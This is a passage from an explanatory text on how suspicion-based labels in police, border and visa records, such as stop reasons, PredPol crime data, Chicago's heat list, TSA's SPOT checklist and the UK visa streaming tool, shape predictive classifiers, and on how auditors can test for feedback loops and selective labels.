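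A developer's choice of label determines how much weight a classifier gives the weak reasons. If officers often ticked "furtive movements", a classifier trained to predict whom they will find suspicious would give that reason a large weight, while one trained to predict whether they will find a weapon would give it none. Legal review does not necessarily remove such cues. For *Floyd v. City of New York*, reviewers sorted the ticked reasons by hand into adequate and inadequate grounds for a stop. They rejected "furtive movements" alone but accepted it together with "high crime area", although neither has any weight in the table.

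The same records can also improve practice. The 6% of stops that the full model ranked highest produced half of all the weapons, a hit rate of about 25%. A simpler rule that officers could apply in their heads would have found half the weapons with 8% of the stops. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for a bulge and one for sights and sounds of crime, and sets a threshold for each area. After court rulings and a change of mayor, New York's police cut weapon stops from 33,683 in the last four months of 2012 to 3,985 in the same months of 2013. The hit rate rose from 3% to 11%, but the model should have achieved 17% with the same number of stops. Even the best version of this model can only choose among people whom officers would have stopped anyway, because the records contain no outcomes for anyone else.

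### Drug records and patrol maps in Oakland

Place-based prediction uses no ticked reasons. The best-known program, PredPol, took three facts about each past incident: its type, place and time. It divided a city into small squares and treated crimes like earthquakes, each of which makes aftershocks nearby more likely. The expected rate of incidents in square *n* at time *t* is

λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*)).

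Here μₙ is the square's usual rate, and the sum runs over earlier incidents there, at times *tᵢ*. Each incident adds θ expected incidents over the following days, and the rate it adds decays exponentially at rate ω. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 a day, a burglary adds 0.02 expected burglaries a day at first and half that a week later. Police then patrol the squares with the highest rates. The company argued that the program could not discriminate as other systems might, because it used no data about race. But each *tᵢ* comes from the police record, and officers' habits can determine which incidents are recorded.

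Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that did not come from police records. They built a synthetic population that matched the city's make-up and used a national health survey, which asks people about their drug use, to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly, but two clusters of largely poor and non-white neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as the areas outside them.

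They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records to see which squares it would select on each day of 2011. The algorithm would have sent extra patrols to black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. In a second run, they assumed that officers would discover 20% more crime in the selected squares, and added those discoveries to the next day's data. The predicted gap between selected squares and the rest widened over the year.

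Lum answered three objections from critics in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The first was that people don't always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live may not be a map of drug crime. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. The second was that PredPol works from crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied that the Oakland file also consisted of crime reports and included incidents that ended without an arrest. The third was that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime at all. Lum conceded this and said that drugs were chosen because an outside measure existed.

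Given that last objection, the simulation shows only that an algorithm of this kind will reproduce a lopsided record, not that the records PredPol's customers used were equally lopsided. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined real predictions. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, PredPol recommended patrols in neighbourhoods with three times the city's average share of Latino residents and twice its share of people on low incomes. In Elgin, Illinois, the neighbourhoods with the fewest predictions were richer than average. These patterns fit Lum and Isaac's account, but they would also appear if burglars were more active in poorer areas. To tell which explanation is right, an auditor would need a measure of burglary that doesn't depend on the police, such as a local survey of victims.

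### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why the gap widens. Its model has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

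Let a visit to A uncover a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. A fair division of patrols would give B 0.11/0.21, or 52.4%. If *x* is the share of black balls, the chance that the next incident on file comes from B is

0.11*x* / (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)).

When *x* is 50%, the next ball has a 52.4% chance of being black, which moves the file towards the right answer. But when *x* reaches 52.4%, the chance is 54.8%, and at 80% it is 81.5%. The chance is always higher than the current share of black balls, so that share cannot settle below 100%. In the long run, B gets every patrol because its crime rate is one percentage point higher.

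If the two districts have the same crime rate, the final division of patrols depends on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of them ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. The officer will then have many recorded incidents to justify that division, even though the crime rates are equal.

The proof concerns the very long run, however. With 100 balls of each colour at the start, district B's share would typically reach 90% only after about 3.5 trillion incidents. The drift becomes a practical problem when the districts differ more or when the program drops old data, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated the drift using Lum and Isaac's figures for the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. They started with 609 and 379 balls, used estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents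 a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of removal each day. Over 1,000 days the patrols converged on the first district, which should have received 56.7% of them.

Their correction discards some of the data. If officers go to district A on 90% of days and district B on the other 10%, the developer discards 90% of the incidents they discover in A and 10% of those in B. The incidents that remain are proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 of A's crime rate and 0.1 × 0.9 of B's, so the patrol pattern cancels out and the urn settles at the true ratio. A developer could instead keep every incident and give it less weight the more often police patrol the area, as survey statisticians do with groups they have sampled too heavily. When the researchers filtered PredPol's input without changing the program, its predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio.

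The method requires a record of how likely a patrol was in each district on each day, and an auditor should ask for that record. It also assumes that a visit uncovers crime in proportion to how much there is. If two districts are alike except that officers search twice as many people per visit in one, the corrected urn will still settle at two to one in favor of that district.

### Crimes reported by the public

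PredPol's founders argued that most such software uses burglaries, robberies and thefts reported by victims, so any feedback loop sends police back to places where people are asking for help. The urn model partly supports them. Ensign and colleagues added reports that arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes. If reports and discoveries count equally and both follow the true crime rates, the formula still misallocates patrols, but the error does not run away. District B gets 53.6% of patrols instead of 52.4%, and the first Oakland district gets about 60% instead of 56.7%.

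Labels taken from crime reports are accurate only if reporting follows crime. Isaac cites a study of American victims from 1973 to 2005 in which only 40% of nonlethal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes were reported to the police, with non-white victims less likely to report. Another study found that the reporting rate for household thefts rose by about 1.5% when a city had 10% more officers per head. In Milwaukee, residents of minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Crime is under-recorded where people distrust the police, so this bias can run in the opposite direction to the bias in arrests. For offences that have a victim, reported crime is a better label than arrests, but it still needs checking against a survey.

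*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports the only field experiment on the question. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days, and a police analyst chose them on the others. Officers didn't know which had chosen them. The algorithm used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

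Across whole divisions, the ethnic mix of people arrested was nearly the same on analyst days and algorithm days, and the total number of arrests did not change significantly. Inside the boxes, the ethnic mix also did not differ significantly, but arrests nearly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on algorithm days (adjusted for an unequal number of days in one division). Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to there being more crime in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

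The arrest counts inside the boxes are too small to be very reassuring. In Southwest division, which had the most arrests, the black share rose from 70% (71 of 102) to 76% (158 of 208). Chance could produce that difference, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

The comparison is also narrower than the title suggests. Analysts draw their maps from police records too, so the trial can show whether the algorithm made arrests more skewed than the analysts did, but not whether arrests were already skewed. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they had no data on stops that ended without an arrest. The trial also could not have detected a slow feedback loop, because incidents from both kinds of day went into the same crime records. The published version discloses that two of the three researchers were co-founders and directors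 of PredPol. The researchers themselves warn that they would be pessimistic about a system that used arrests, or offences that officers have discretion over, as its data.

The Oakland and Los Angeles studies agree on that point. An auditor should first find out which offences are in the training file and who reported them. Whether the patrols reduced crime is a separate question. In the Los Angeles trial, the algorithm's maps were associated with a 7.4% drop in crime and the analysts' maps with a 3.5% drop, but the difference was too imprecise to show that the algorithm was better. The city's police stopped using the program in 2020. A year earlier, MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* had described an official audit that found few sound ways to assess the program.

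### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Errors matter more when scores are assigned to people, because an error stays attached to the person. In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, aged 22, unannounced and warned him not to commit further crimes. According to Lum and Isaac, McDaniel had no violent record and no recent contact with the police. He was on a "heat list" of about 400 people, the pilot version of the Strategic Subject List.

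The list's label, "party to violence", covered anyone who would be the victim or offender in a shooting (within 18 months, in later versions). It therefore grouped people who needed protection with people who might need arresting. The 426 people on the pilot list were chosen from a network of people who had been arrested together. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation by the research institute RAND, compared them with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. If so, the list helped cause the arrests, and they are not an independent check on it. They also note that even someone at "very high risk" of homicide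 may have a yearly risk of only about 1%.

By July 2018 the Chicago police had scored 399,412 people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs to the fifth version of the model as shootings and assaults the person had suffered, age at latest arrest, arrests for violence, weapons and narcotics, gang affiliation, and whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling. Everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor driving offence, received a score. People who had been shot but never arrested were not scored because the police had no identification number for victims.

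The inspector general's complaints amount to a catalogue of label and feature errors:

- Arrests counted even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted.
- Some files showed crimes after the person's death, or more weapon offences in four years than in ten.
- The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who had stayed out of trouble kept his old one.
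- Staff misunderstood what the score meant. About 16% of those with a score were recorded as confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the share of members and associates at 95%.

From March 2015, arrest reports included the scores, so prosecutors could see them. People the police had warned because of their scores could face harsher charges if they were arrested again. Nobody evaluated versions two to five. The final version, which replaced scores with broad tiers, no longer used narcotics arrests or gang affiliation. The department shut the programme down in November 2019. The federal grant had run out, and the department had made no plan to continue without one and had never obtained the model from the university team that ran it.

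### Los Angeles's points system

The Los Angeles police ranked people without machine learning. Under a programme called LASER, each of the city's 21 police areas listed its top 12 "chronic offenders". Techdirt's *LAPD Watchdog Says Department's Data-Based Policing Is Producing Nothing But Wasted Time* (2019), a hostile account of the official audit, reports that people received points for arrests, gang affiliation, being on probation or parole, and recent contacts with the police. Officers could also nominate people.

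Giving points for police contacts creates a feedback loop, even without an algorithm. Suppose a gun arrest is worth five points and each contact is worth one, and two men have five points each. Officers visit the first man every month because he is on the list. After a year he has 17 points and the second man still has five, though neither has done anything new.

The *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, found that 44% of the "chronic offenders" on the lists had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest involving a gun, although the programme was meant to reduce violence. The inspector general generally could not tell whether officers had visited people because of the programme or for other reasons, and so could not properly evaluate it, MyNewsLA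 reported. The department suspended the lists in August 2018 after public criticism. The police chief ended them in April 2019, telling the commissioners that the department would not use programmes that fail to produce results, according to Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program*.

LASER's points and Chicago's scores need different audits. When officials set the points by hand, the weights themselves are the rule of thumb. An auditor can read them and ask why a contact counts at all, but no data support them until somebody compares the totals with later events. When a program learns the weights from data, the auditor has to find out what the label was and who produced it. The three-point rule that Goel and colleagues proposed for New York looks much like LASER's system, but its points came from several hundred thousand recorded searches, including the ones that found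 nothing.

### Britain since 2025

Predictive tools are still widespread in British policing. In *Automated Racism*, published in February 2025, Amnesty International UK reported that nearly three-quarters of the country's police forces had used them, 32 to forecast places and 11 to assess individuals. It argued that relying on records such as stops and searches sends police back to poor and black communities, and called for a ban. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that forces use many kinds of data to direct limited resources, including to the areas with the most reported crime. PredPol's founders made the same defence, which holds only for tools that use victims' reports and not records of stops. The government has since announced a crime-forecasting map of England and Wales, due by 2030, that is to combine data from police, councils and social services.

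Individual scoring also continues as research. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study, originally called the Homicide Prediction Project, which used police and probation data to look for signs that a person might kill. Statewatch said the files covered up to half a million people, some without convictions, and included details such as self-harm. The ministry replied that it had used data only on people with at least one conviction, and that the work was for research only.

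If the ministry ever used such a model, the low base rate would be a serious obstacle, as it was for SKYNET. If 100 of 500,000 people will kill someone, a model that finds half of them with a false alarm rate of 1% will also wrongly flag about 5,000 others. Homicide is a better label than most in police files, because killings usually come to light regardless of where officers patrol. But the records of arrests and police contacts used as features still depend on whom officers chose to watch.

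## Checking labels taken from border and visa decisions

Border and visa files, unlike records of police searches, contain few outcomes that could confirm officers' decisions. When a visa officer refuses an applicant as a likely overstayer, the applicant doesn't make the trip that would have shown whether the refusal was right. Developers therefore have to use substitutes for outcomes, such as a traveller's demeanour, officers' past decisions, or statistics about people of the same nationality.

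### Points for whistling and staring

From 2007 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) deployed officers at airports to look for signs of stress, fear and deception, under a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). By 2012 the programme employed about 3,000 officers at 176 airports. The Intercept (2015) published the programme's confidential checklist. Officers added one point each for fidgeting, whistling and sweaty palms, two each for a rigid posture and a "cold penetrating stare", and three for appearing to be in disguise. They took off one point for women over 55 and men over 65, and two for an apparent married couple who were both over 55. A 60-year-old man who fidgeted and stood rigidly would score three, while a woman of the same age would score two for the same behaviour.

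Two officers watched the queue, usually observing each passenger for less than 30 seconds. A passenger who reached a set number of points had a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, while the officers kept adding points. If the total reached a second threshold, or the officers found something like a forged passport, they called the police. Officers recorded the signs on a standard form, and TSA's *SPOT Referral Report User Guide* (2013) gave instructions for completing it.

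The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found little support for the behavioural signs. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) drew on four reviews covering more than 400 studies. People in those studies who judged from behaviour whether someone was lying were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the reviews found that training in fields such as law enforcement made no difference. Another found that liars in experiments tend to move less than usual, whereas people generally expect them to fidget.

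The officers did not apply the signs consistently either. GAO interviewed 25 of them, and 21 said that colleagues could interpret some behaviours differently. Over two years, officers' referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours worked, and the airport where they worked explained more of the variation than anything else GAO tested. TSA suggested that airports had different passengers but could not supply the data to check this.

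At the 49 airports GAO studied, about 61,000 referrals led to 8,700 calls to the police and 365 arrests, or 0.6% of referrals. The database listed reasons for arrest such as drugs, outstanding warrants and undeclared currency. None of these shows that someone planned to attack an aircraft, and TSA officials said they rarely, if ever, learned how other agencies' investigations had ended. The referral records therefore can't be used to check whether a referred passenger was planning an attack.

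No released document shows that anyone trained a classifier on SPOT referrals. The closest known attempt is a study that the Department of Homeland Security published in 2011. Its contractor used 247,630 referral records to test which of 41 signs were associated with forged documents, prohibited items or an arrest. The contractor found 14, and GAO found 18 when it analysed all the records at once. But GAO considered the data too unreliable for this kind of analysis. Officers had learned to look for 94 signs and related indicators, but the database accepted only eight behaviours per passenger, so a sign might be missing only because the officer had already entered eight others.

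The same study compared 23,265 passengers chosen by SPOT with 71,589 chosen at random, a sound design because random selection can reveal the base rate. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the measure. However, the arrest measure depended partly on the SPOT points. If officers refer a passenger at four points and call the police at six, a passenger chosen by SPOT needs only two more points to meet a police officer, while one chosen at random usually needs six. People who never meet the police are not arrested, so SPOT would produce more arrests even if both groups were equally law-abiding. Officers also knew how each passenger had been selected, and at one airport they made "random" choices by calling out whatever number came to mind.

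In a small study of a similar programme in another country, passengers chosen for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen ones to face further questioning. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers chosen for their behaviour with others who had similar physical attributes. They concluded that profiling explained more of the original result than behaviour did.

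The Department of Homeland Security disputed GAO's analysis and refused to limit the programme's funding, though TSA later reduced it and shortened the list to 36 signs. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) checked all 178 sources that TSA cited for the new list. Of these, 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three provided valid evidence, and they supported eight of the 36 signs. TSA had no valid evidence for the other 28, though they might still work.

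### Training a lie detector on actors

GAO noted in 2013 that automated analysis of faces and voices looked more promising than human observation, although it was at an early stage. Between 2016 and 2019 the European Union funded such a system, iBorderCtrl. Before travellers reached the border, an animated border guard was meant to question them while software analysed their faces.

The developers needed videos of people known to be lying, so they made their own. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes how 32 volunteers packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions from a still image of a guard. Fifteen told the truth. The other 17 each received a false name and life story, and an accomplice put a forbidden item in a perfume box in their case. The item was seeds, soap powder standing in for drugs, or a test tube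 standing in for a biological hazard. Software recorded 38 kinds of facial information, such as whether an eye was half closed, and summarised them second by second. This produced about 86,600 examples, roughly half of them labelled deceptive.

As with the fights that police acted out in Mannheim, whoever labelled the videos didn't have to guess at intentions. But the examples came from only 32 volunteers, and those who lied about soap powder in a perfume box didn't risk prison. An honest refugee at a real border may also be far more frightened than any of the volunteers. The paper appears to label whole interviews rather than single answers. If so, whenever a "deceptive" volunteer answered a question truthfully, such as how many items were in the case, that answer went into the training data as a lie.

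The researchers first tested the software on other moments from the same people's interviews, where it was right about 96% of the time. They then held back one truthful and one deceptive volunteer at a time and trained on the other 30. Over nine such tests, accuracy averaged 76% for truthful volunteers and 74% for deceptive ones. Accuracy probably dropped mostly because the software could no longer recognise individual faces and habits.

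Accuracy ranged from 10% to 100% across the nine liars tested. A rough 95% confidence interval for their average runs from 47% to 100%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The groups were also unbalanced by sex, with liars making up seven of the ten women but ten of the 22 men. A program that called every woman a liar and every man truthful would therefore be right about 19 of the 32 volunteers, or 59%. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledged the imbalance and called for more data from a more diverse group.

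Even the average figures would be of little use at a border where few travellers lie. If they held for whole interviews and ten travellers in 10,000 were lying, only 0.3% of the travellers flagged as liars would be lying.

Giovanni Buttarelli, then the EU's data protection supervisor, told The Intercept (2019) that the system might discriminate by ethnic origin. Later critics questioned the whole idea. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2022) examines its supposed "biomarkers of deceit" in light of the history of lie detection, and Minkin and Brandner argue in *Borderline decisions* that using automatic deception detection at EU borders lacks justification. The developers answered part of this criticism by saying that their software learns combinations of many small movements rather than relying on any one sign of lying. This avoids the crude weights of the SPOT list, but it makes the learned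 rule harder to inspect and doesn't make acted lies any more like real ones.

Outsiders could not examine all of the project's records. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for its documents on the project and sued when it withheld many of them. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ordered wider access to material that was not commercially sensitive, but let the agency withhold the rest to protect the companies' commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023. An auditor of a publicly funded system may therefore still have to rely on what its developers choose to publish.

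### Refusals that led to more refusals

From 2015, UK visa officials sorted applications by risk with a "streaming tool", a decision tree whose yes-or-no questions led to a green, amber or red rating. Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, reported that officials updated the tool with feedback from decision makers and data on known abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions. Officers in Croydon were expected to decide 75 green visit applications a day or 25 red ones. Over a shift of seven and a half hours, that allows six minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one.

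The UK government kept a list of suspect nationalities, and any visa applicant from a listed country automatically received a red rating, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). Other nationalities could also contribute to an amber or red rating. A nationality could join the list if it was associated with many "adverse events", which included overstaying and working illegally, but also having a visa application refused. Red applications were refused most often, and those refusals then counted as grounds for keeping the nationality on the list. This resembles the feedback loops in police patrol data.

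Bolt published the results for visit visas decided at Croydon in January and February 2017.

| Rating | Applications | Issued | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.6% | 51.4% |

These figures could mean that the tool identified weak applications, or that officers refused more red applications because they were red. The office's procedures did encourage officers to agree with the rating. An officer who approved a red application had to justify it to a senior colleague, and managers had to review green refusals and red approvals but not decisions that matched the rating. When inspectors disputed certain decisions, managers appeared to cite the rating to defend them. But officers approved nearly half of the red applications, so they were not simply following the ratings. For applications to settle in the UK, they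 approved a larger share of red cases (72%) than of amber ones (63%).

An auditor could test whether the tool's ratings influence visa decisions by giving officers a random sample of applications with the ratings hidden. If the refusal rates stayed the same, the ratings had not influenced the decisions. The refusals could still be wrong, since the officers might share the tool's assumptions.

Bolt warned that the tool could become a "de facto decision-making tool". The Home Office, the ministry responsible, disagreed that streaming determined officers' decisions. In a later report, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration recommended giving applicants more information about the tool, but accepted that "unscrupulous parties" might exploit too much openness.

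The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with help from the legal group Foxglove. According to Monckton Chambers (2020), whose barristers represented it, the charity argued that the tool discriminated by race, encouraged confirmation bias, and was irrational because of the loop. On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool, and the Home Office suspended it on 7 August. The government denied that the tool was discriminatory, and the Home Office told BBC News that it was already reviewing how the tool worked. No judge ruled on the case, so the withdrawal does not establish that the tool was unlawful.

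Its eventual replacement, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, which sends applications to junior or senior officers, still used nationality. *An inspection of visit visa operations*, carried out by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration in December 2022 and January 2023, examined the tool. Of its 42 risk profiles, 41 marked applications as complex. Ministers approved a list of nationalities for closer examination, based on asylum claims and, still, on refusal rates. One profile covered all applicants of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visit visa in a certain way. The justification was that about 6% of those who matched it had claimed asylum after receiving a visa.

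Inspectors found other rules of thumb outside the official profiles. Staff who entered applications had targets of 50 to 70 a day, and one said they were "just looking for trigger words". One office kept its own guidance in a digital notebook, which inspectors considered a set of unofficial risk profiles. In one office, staff had to refer all first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, although the official guidance did not require it. Labels taken from these offices' decisions would also reflect the notebook and the referral rule, neither of which appears in the tool's specification.

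The inspectors were more positive about how officers made decisions. Officers said they judged the evidence and ignored the routing, and in 81 of the 100 cases sampled the inspectors saw no sign that routing had influenced the outcome. In most of the other 19, officers had used a standard sentence saying they had taken the routing into account. At Croydon, officers checking applications selected by the tool found 80 to 100 forgeries in one week, notably more than before. A forged bank statement is a much better label than a refusal because a bank can confirm the forgery, but the number found still depends on whose statements officers check.

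### Canada's rules from officers and from old files

Canada's immigration department began triaging online visitor-visa applications from China and India by computer in 2018, and extended the system to all visitor-visa applications from abroad in 2022. The department's published impact assessments describe some rules that experienced officers wrote and others that a machine-learning program derived from past decisions. The system automatically approves the simplest applications on eligibility, but an officer still checks matters such as security and criminal records. Officers assess the remaining applications in full.

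As with Chicago's scores, auditing the learned rules means examining the labels, which here are officers' past decisions. If officers refused applicants from one country more readily than equally qualified applicants from another, the program will label fewer applications from the first country "simple". A 2021 focus-group study for the department gives some reason to worry about those decisions. Employees reported that colleagues referred to certain African countries as "the dirty 30". These reports are evidence about attitudes, and any effect on the decisions used for training can only be inferred.

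The department's main safeguard is that the system never refuses an application or recommends refusal. Officers also check a sample of the applications it would approve. This limits the harm from a bad label to a delay rather than a refusal. But checking approvals only reveals people the system approved too easily. To find those it wrongly left in the slow queue, the department would also have to review that queue, using officers who did not know how the system had sorted the applications. Immigration lawyers have also complained that applicants cannot see the rules, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular rule caused a delay.

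### How extra questioning changes a nationality's record

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System, or ETIAS, will screen travellers who do not need a visa for most of Europe. Its founding law, Regulation 2018/1240, allows officials to define risk indicators from statistics about groups, including abnormal rates of overstaying, refused entry and refused ETIAS authorisations. An indicator can combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. It cannot be based on age or sex alone, or on information that reveals race or religion. If an application matches an indicator, an official must assess it individually and may not refuse it automatically because of the match.

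In this invented example, two nationalities behave identically, but border officers question one of them more often. In each group, 2% of travellers have a real ground for refusal. Questioning always reveals it, but officers also mistakenly refuse 1% of the other people they question.

| | Nationality A | Nationality B |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Questioned at length | 1,000 | 4,000 |
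| Refused for a real reason | 20 | 80 |
| Refused by mistake | 10 | 39 |
| Refusals as a share of all travellers | 0.30% | 1.19% |
| Refusals as a share of those questioned | 3% | 3% |

Nationality B's refusal rate is four times as high only because officers questioned four times as many of its members. If officials made the nationality a risk indicator and officers questioned 8,000 of the next 10,000, the rate would double to 2.4%. As with police searches, the last row requires records of the people whom officers questioned and let go, which a sample of refusals does not contain. For example, *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK*, conducted by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration between September 2025 and February 2026, examined 100 case files involving a refusal decision. A reader of such files can find badly reasoned refusals,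 but cannot tell how often officers questioned each nationality.

Overstaying is a better label, because the EU's Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, compares the dates on which people arrive and leave. But questioning affects the overstay rate too, since people refused at the border cannot overstay. Suppose everyone with a real ground for refusal would have overstayed. After the first round of questioning, 180 of the 9,970 people admitted from A overstay (1.8%), and 120 of the 9,881 from B (1.2%). B looks four times as risky as A when measured by refusals, but A looks about one and a half times as risky as B when measured by overstays. The overstay rate is also of little use for predicting what any one traveller will do, since more than 98% of the people admitted from each country left on time.

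The EU planned to start ETIAS in the last quarter of 2026, after several postponements, so by early December it could have produced only a few weeks of decisions. The law creates a Fundamental Rights Guidance Board to assess the system's effects on privacy and discrimination. The board can make recommendations but cannot veto an indicator. One of its members, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, warned in 2017 that the screening rules could lead to discriminatory profiling. The board's most useful request would be for the number of people questioned, by nationality, alongside every refusal rate.

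### Tools for immigration enforcement

Similar tools now help officials choose whom to investigate, detain or remove. The UK Home Office uses one to decide which engaged couples to investigate for a sham marriage. Local Government Lawyer reports a claim by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, that couples of certain nationalities fail the tool's assessment at disproportionate rates. This could reflect real differences in how often sham marriages occur, biased labels or both. A fair test would require investigating a random sample of couples who passed.

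Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends which cases enforcement staff should pursue. In 2024 Privacy International, a campaign group, published documents it had obtained about IPIC, and in 2025 it complained to the UK's data protection regulator. Staff must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but they can accept one with a click. The Home Office describes IPIC as a rules-based system and says that a person reviews every recommendation. No public record shows that anyone has trained a model on those reviews. If someone did, the labels would be poor, because a busy officer might accept a recommendation without agreeing with it.

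The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was using ELITE, a tool made by the software company Palantir. The tool maps possible deportation targets and gives a confidence score for each person's address. Agents can check an address by visiting it, much as an annotator can check whether a picture shows a truck, but finding the person at home does not show that the government has legal grounds to deport them.

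ICE also has a model called the Hurricane Score, which estimates how likely people under its supervision are to abscond. According to the Department of Homeland Security's list of AI uses, it learns from earlier cases. Absconding is an outcome rather than a suspicion, so this label is better than most in immigration files. But an auditor would need to know who decided that someone had absconded, and on what evidence. Many of these people check in through a smartphone app, and a missed check-in could mean that someone has fled or that their phone has broken.

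## Testing a trained model for inherited proxies

An auditor can test a classifier trained on labels like these, or the scores it has produced, for the rules of thumb behind those labels. Some tests can make a poor cue look sound, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 10,000 travellers pass through an airport and 100 of them are smuggling. Customs analysts believe that smugglers tend to pay for their tickets in cash. They label some travellers "suspect", and officers search all of them. A developer then trains a classifier on the labels, and it reproduces them closely.

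| | Paid in cash | Paid by card |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Smugglers | 40 (2%) | 60 (0.75%) |
| Labelled "suspect" | 200 (10%) | 80 (1%) |
| Smugglers among the suspects (hit rate) | 20 (10%) | 6 (7.5%) |
| Innocent travellers labelled "suspect" | 180 of 1,960 (9.2%) | 74 of 7,940 (0.93%) |
| Smugglers not labelled | 20 of 40 (50%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |

The cue has some value, since cash payers are 2.7 times as likely to be smuggling (2% divided by 0.75%). But the analysts label them ten times as often, and the classifier learns the larger ratio. The only results customs can see are the hit rates, which seem to justify the cue because searches of cash payers succeed slightly more often. An innocent person who pays in cash is about ten times as likely to be searched as one who pays by card.

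### Comparing scores with a reference outcome

The most direct test compares the model's scores with reference outcomes, for people it flagged and people it cleared. In the example, this test would reveal the tenfold gap in false alarms and the 54 smugglers who paid by card and went unnoticed.

Customs cannot run this test on its own files, because officers searched only the suspects. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty in American bail hearings, where a court cannot learn whether a defendant would fail to return unless the judge releases that defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem extends well beyond criminal justice, particularly to decisions that screen people in or out.

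A developer might try to get rid of the analysts' bias by training on search results instead of suspicions. The table compares the options.

| What the developer uses as the label | Cash | Card | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, which nobody has | 2% | 0.75% | 2.7 |
| The analysts' suspicion | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Search results, counting everyone else as innocent | 1% | 0.075% | 13.3 |
| Search results, leaving everyone else out | 10% | 7.5% | 1.3 |

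Counting unsearched travellers as innocent exaggerates the cue's value even more than the analysts did, but leaving them out hides most of its real value. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained without them estimates whether a person already under suspicion is guilty, rather than whether any given person is.

Some developers use a second model to estimate the missing outcomes, an approach that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses. If that model were trained only on the 280 searched travellers, it would predict that 10% of all cash payers and 7.5% of all card payers were smuggling, for a total of 800 smugglers instead of 100.

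Statisticians can also give extra weight to the kinds of people whom officers rarely search. This works only if officers searched at least a few people of every kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that this is seldom true, because people on whom all decision-makers agree may never enter the labelled data. When officers may also have reacted to something nobody recorded, such as a nervous answer, the method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a range of possible answers instead of a single figure.

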